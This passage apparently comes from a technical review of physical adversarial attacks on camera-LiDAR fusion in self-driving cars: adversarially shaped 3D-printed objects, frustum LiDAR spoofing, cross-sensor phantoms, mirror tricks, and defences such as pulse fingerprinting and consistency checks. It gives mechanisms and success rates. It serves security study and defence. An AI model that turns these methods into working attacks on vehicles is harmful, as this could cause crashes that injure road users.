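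camera's confidence + LiDAR's confidence + λ × roughness of the surface

averaged over many positions and rotations. No corner may move more than 2 centimetres along any axis, and the roughness term keeps the object printable and inconspicuous.

Improving the shape step by step requires calculating how a slight movement of a corner would change this sum. That is difficult because LiDAR software often divides space into cells and counts the points in each. The count stays the same while a point moves within a cell, then jumps when the point crosses the boundary. The team replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve. A trial-and-error search that didn't use the curve hid the cone in only 9% of scenes, compared with 100% for the full method.

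The team attacked the camera and LiDAR detectors of Apollo and Autoware, which merge detections by fixed rules. It counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, since no merging rule can recover an object that neither detector found. It tested four combinations of camera and LiDAR networks, with 100 KITTI scenes for each object. Both detectors missed the cone and a bench in every scene, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in was missed in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random dents of about the same average size as the computed ones hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so most of the effect came from the computed shape.

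These were white-box attacks. Toy cars computed for one combination of networks worked on the others about 75% of the time, but most pairs of combinations share a network, so this is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on an unknown system.

The physical evidence is more limited. The team drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR around a printed cube 75 centimetres wide. An older Apollo LiDAR network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. The team then lost access to the car and never tested the camera at full scale. It built a miniature road with a printed cone about 15 centimetres tall and scaled up the LiDAR points. Both sensors missed this cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19. But the miniature test covered only positions equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, which is too close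 to brake in time at most speeds.

In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal one in all 100. Hitting a plastic cone does little harm in itself, but cones usually mark something a car should avoid. Nobody in the study drove a complete driverless car towards one of these objects.

Simple defences helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data cut the success rate from 100% to 66% without making the system miss normal cones, and retraining YOLOv3 on altered objects cut it to 69%. The team did not redesign its objects to get around either defence. The team also suggested adding radar or mounting more sensors at different positions, though it expected altered shapes to affect radar too. Adding radar does not guarantee protection, since *AdvMTO* (2026) cites later work that attacks the fusion of camera, LiDAR and radar.

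Cao and colleagues did not test networks that merge camera and LiDAR data internally. Tu and colleagues hid vehicles from such a network using roof objects that also appeared in both sensors' data. *AdvMTO* extends the idea to detectors that use a bird's-eye view and earlier frames. It calculates both sensors' data from the same object as the scene changes.

### The frustum attack

False LiDAR points can also deceive a fusion system when the camera image is correct. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker sends pulses that the sensor mistakes for echoes of its own. The sensor calculates distance by multiplying an echo's delay by the speed of light and halving the result, so a false pulse that arrives 267 nanoseconds after the sensor fires produces a point at 40 metres, where there may be nothing.

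Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first placed false LiDAR points without regard to the camera. LiDAR-only networks often detected a vehicle where the team had put a cluster of points close in front of the car. Three networks that combine camera and LiDAR data generally did so in less than 5% of cases, because the image showed no vehicle in that direction. A fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

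The team then put the false points in line with a real vehicle. A camera box gives an object's direction but not its distance, so it corresponds to a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A section of such a pyramid is called a frustum. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead fills a box 90 pixels wide. A false point 35 metres ahead falls inside the same box if it is within about 1.6 metres of the line through the car's centre. The fusion system then has a camera detection that matches the false points, although the camera recorded the nearer car.

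Some networks start with the camera's bounding box and look for one object among the LiDAR points inside the pyramid of space that the box covers. These networks can miss the real car altogether. In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 genuine LiDAR points, and researchers added 20 false ones about 7 metres behind it. The network reported a single car at the false position.

The study covered eight perception systems, three using only LiDAR and five combining it with a camera. The team ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven of them and tested the eighth, Apollo, separately. For vehicles 15 to 60 metres away, the attack could create a false object in nearly 100% of cases on every network, although the rate dipped for one network beyond 40 metres. At 35 metres, it could also hide about half of the real vehicles from every network except EPNet.

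A vehicle counts as "attackable" in these figures if at least one of the many settings tried worked. The settings ranged from 2 to 200 false points, placed from 10 metres in front of the vehicle to 30 metres behind it. An attacker on the road wouldn't know which setting will work, so the success rate of a single attempt would be lower. The attack didn't need much precision, though, since a random cluster worked about as well as points copied from a real car. With the best placement, most networks needed fewer than 20 points on average.

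Existing defences mostly failed because they look for physical contradictions that this attack avoids. CARLO rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. Few pulses pass through a fake object placed behind a real car, because the car blocks them, so at least 99.7% of the attacks on fused networks still succeeded. ShadowCatcher, which examines the empty area behind an object, stopped more attacks but also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects that the fused networks detected.

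A car's apparent size is another possible check. In the example above, a box that fits a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres would imply a width of 2.3 metres at 32 metres. That is too wide for most cars but not for a lorry, so the check would work better against larger displacements. Two cameras could measure the distance directly, but Hallyburton and colleagues argue that LIFE, a defence that uses a stereo camera, would miss the attack because it compares distances at only a few points.

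A false object has to last several frames to affect driving. In a simulated junction, the team placed ten clusters over two seconds, each closer than the last. The network and tracker accepted eight, and the predicted path led to a collision about a second later. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away. A car with adaptive cruise control might then speed up towards it. In another test, the team altered recorded sensor data and replayed Apollo's commands in a simulator. Apollo braked hard for a false object.

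The team used real hardware to move a cluster of false points back and forth behind a real car. The LiDAR and the spoofing device both stood still, so the team did not have to aim at a moving sensor.

### A phantom in both sensors

The frustum attack needs a real vehicle for the camera to detect. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, April 2026) proposes an attack that needs no real object. One device would project an infrared image that the camera mistakes for a car or pedestrian, much as infrared light alters the appearance of signs, and a second device would add LiDAR points at the matching position.

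They simulated the attack without building either device, pasting a picture of a car or pedestrian into each of 400 KITTI scenes and adding a matching cluster of LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector, PointPillars, reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), finding 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians. A success required the right label, a box overlapping the intended position and a confidence above 0.5. The detected pedestrians had an average confidence of only 0.56.

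The main problem with this result is that PointPillars was designed as a LiDAR network, and Hallyburton and colleagues used it as one of their three LiDAR-only systems. Khan and Hasan describe a step that attaches image features to the LiDAR points before detection, but they did not test the picture and the points separately. The false points alone might have produced all 342 detections. The experiment shows only that the detector usually reports an object when given a realistic cluster of points, as it was trained to do. To show that agreement between two sensors deceived a fusion system, the experiment would need a fused network that reports the object when given the points and the picture together, but not when given the points alone.

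The reasoning behind the attack is still plausible, since a system that receives matching false data from both sensors has nothing to contradict them, but producing such data on a road would be difficult. The LiDAR used for KITTI takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres. The attacker has to get both signals to the car within the same processing cycle, update their positions continuously, and have a good estimate of how the car's camera and LiDAR are aligned. The projection is also vulnerable to strong sunlight and infrared filters, as are the infrared attacks on signs.

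### Mirrors

A mirror can mislead a LiDAR without emitting any signal. If a pulse travels 5 metres to a mirror, 6 metres on to a wall and back along the same path, the sensor records a point 11 metres away, in line with the mirror and 6 metres behind it. A mirror can also hide an object behind it by reflecting pulses towards the ground or the sky.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects outdoors. A mirror in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the LiDAR data at every angle they tried, and Autoware marked the place as free road. They created a false object with a mirror-tile array costing about $60. Autoware reported a vehicle with 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six. Driving autonomously at 8 km/h, the test car stopped for the false vehicle, either before a turn or abruptly in the middle of it, depending on the mirror's angle.

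Autoware's main detector in these tests used only LiDAR, so the braking doesn't show that mirrors defeat fusion. Yahia and colleagues describe the phantoms as visible only to LiDAR and propose a camera as a cross-check. But mirrors also reflect visible light, so a camera would record the reflected wall inside the mirror's frame. A mirror in front of a cone would also block the camera's view of it. One mirror might therefore mislead both sensors, though the team didn't test whether a camera detector would make the same mistake.

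They also warn that a naive consistency check could cause "high-risk false alarms". At night, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly. A system that treats every such disagreement as an attack would discard the correct detection and drive on. The check therefore has to allow for how well each sensor works in the current light and weather.

A thermal camera provided an independent check. It showed the mirror as a cool panel on warm asphalt and recorded no separate heat source at the phantom's position. However, a thermal camera may not be able to resolve a small or distant mirror.

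### What newer LiDARs resist

Many older LiDARs send pulses in a regular rhythm, so an attacker can predict when to send a false echo. Newer models randomise the timing, a feature manufacturers introduced to prevent interference between LiDARs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which presents an attack that injects false points, considers this an effective defence against injection. Random timing should also hinder the frustum attack, which needs false points at a chosen distance.

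Randomization is much less effective against an attack that erases objects. The attacker floods the sensor with rapid pulses, which mask the real echoes and scatter the points at random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites evidence that neither random timing nor pulse fingerprinting is enough to stop such an attack from erasing pedestrians.

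A LiDAR with fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs separated by a random gap and accepts only echoes with the same gap. If an attacker floods the sensor with pulses, some pairs will have the right gap by chance. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) developed a removal attack that also works against fingerprinted LiDARs. They tested removal on a vehicle running Autoware and travelling at 5 km/h on a private road at night.

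Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose varying the pulses' relative strength as well as the gap between them. If the first pulse is twice as strong as the second, the first echo should also be twice as strong as the second, whether the pulses hit a white van or a dark coat. If a random pair of false pulses had a one in ten chance of matching the gap and, independently, a one in ten chance of matching the strength ratio, it would have a one in a hundred chance of matching both.

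In an indoor test with a pedestrian target 40 metres away, the flood made every measurement fail without this protection. With it, the system recovered 73% of the points. The team applied the check afterwards to data from two separate scans, so the chip has not yet done this in real time. The test also did not include attackers who capture the LiDAR's own pulses and send them back, which would preserve both the gap and the ratio. LiDAR that varies the frequency of a continuous beam is harder to deceive with outside light but costs more.

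Software can also look for false objects after the LiDAR has recorded them. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a check that uses earlier frames to predict where objects should be and flags detections that do not fit. It caught more than 98% of false cars, but each one appeared in only one frame and so had no history. A false object that approaches gradually, like the one at Hallyburton and colleagues' junction, builds up a history. Such a check also can't restore a real pedestrian whose echoes the LiDAR has lost.

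### Cost, equipment and aiming

Attackers can target cameras with inexpensive printed patches but typically need lasers, light detectors or industrial 3D printers to alter LiDAR data, according to *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection* (2025). The main exception is mirrors, which can alter LiDAR data without such equipment.

| Attack | Equipment | Aiming | Most realistic test |
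|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker or poster | Ordinary or large-format print | None once in place | Cars on sale |
| Object shaped for both sensors | Large 3D print | None once in place | LiDAR on a real car; both sensors only in miniature |
| Frustum attack | Laser and precise timing | At the LiDAR, in line with a real vehicle | Real LiDAR, standing still |
| Coordinated phantom | Infrared projector and LiDAR spoofer | Both signals aligned and synchronized | Altered data only |
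| Mirrors | About 60 dollars of mirror tiles | Angle set for the expected route | Autoware car at 8 km/h |

Cao and colleagues say online services make 3D printing convenient, but they made their own cone in miniature, partly because a full-size one needed an industrial printer. Like a sticker, such an object needs no power or operator once it is made.

An attacker using a laser has to keep it aimed at the moving sensor for as long as the deception is meant to last. Sato and colleagues built a system that tracks a vehicle and aims the laser automatically, but this requires equipment that a sticker attack doesn't need.

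An attacker who only wants to change how a car reads a sign does not need to deceive the LiDAR, because cars usually read signs with the camera alone.
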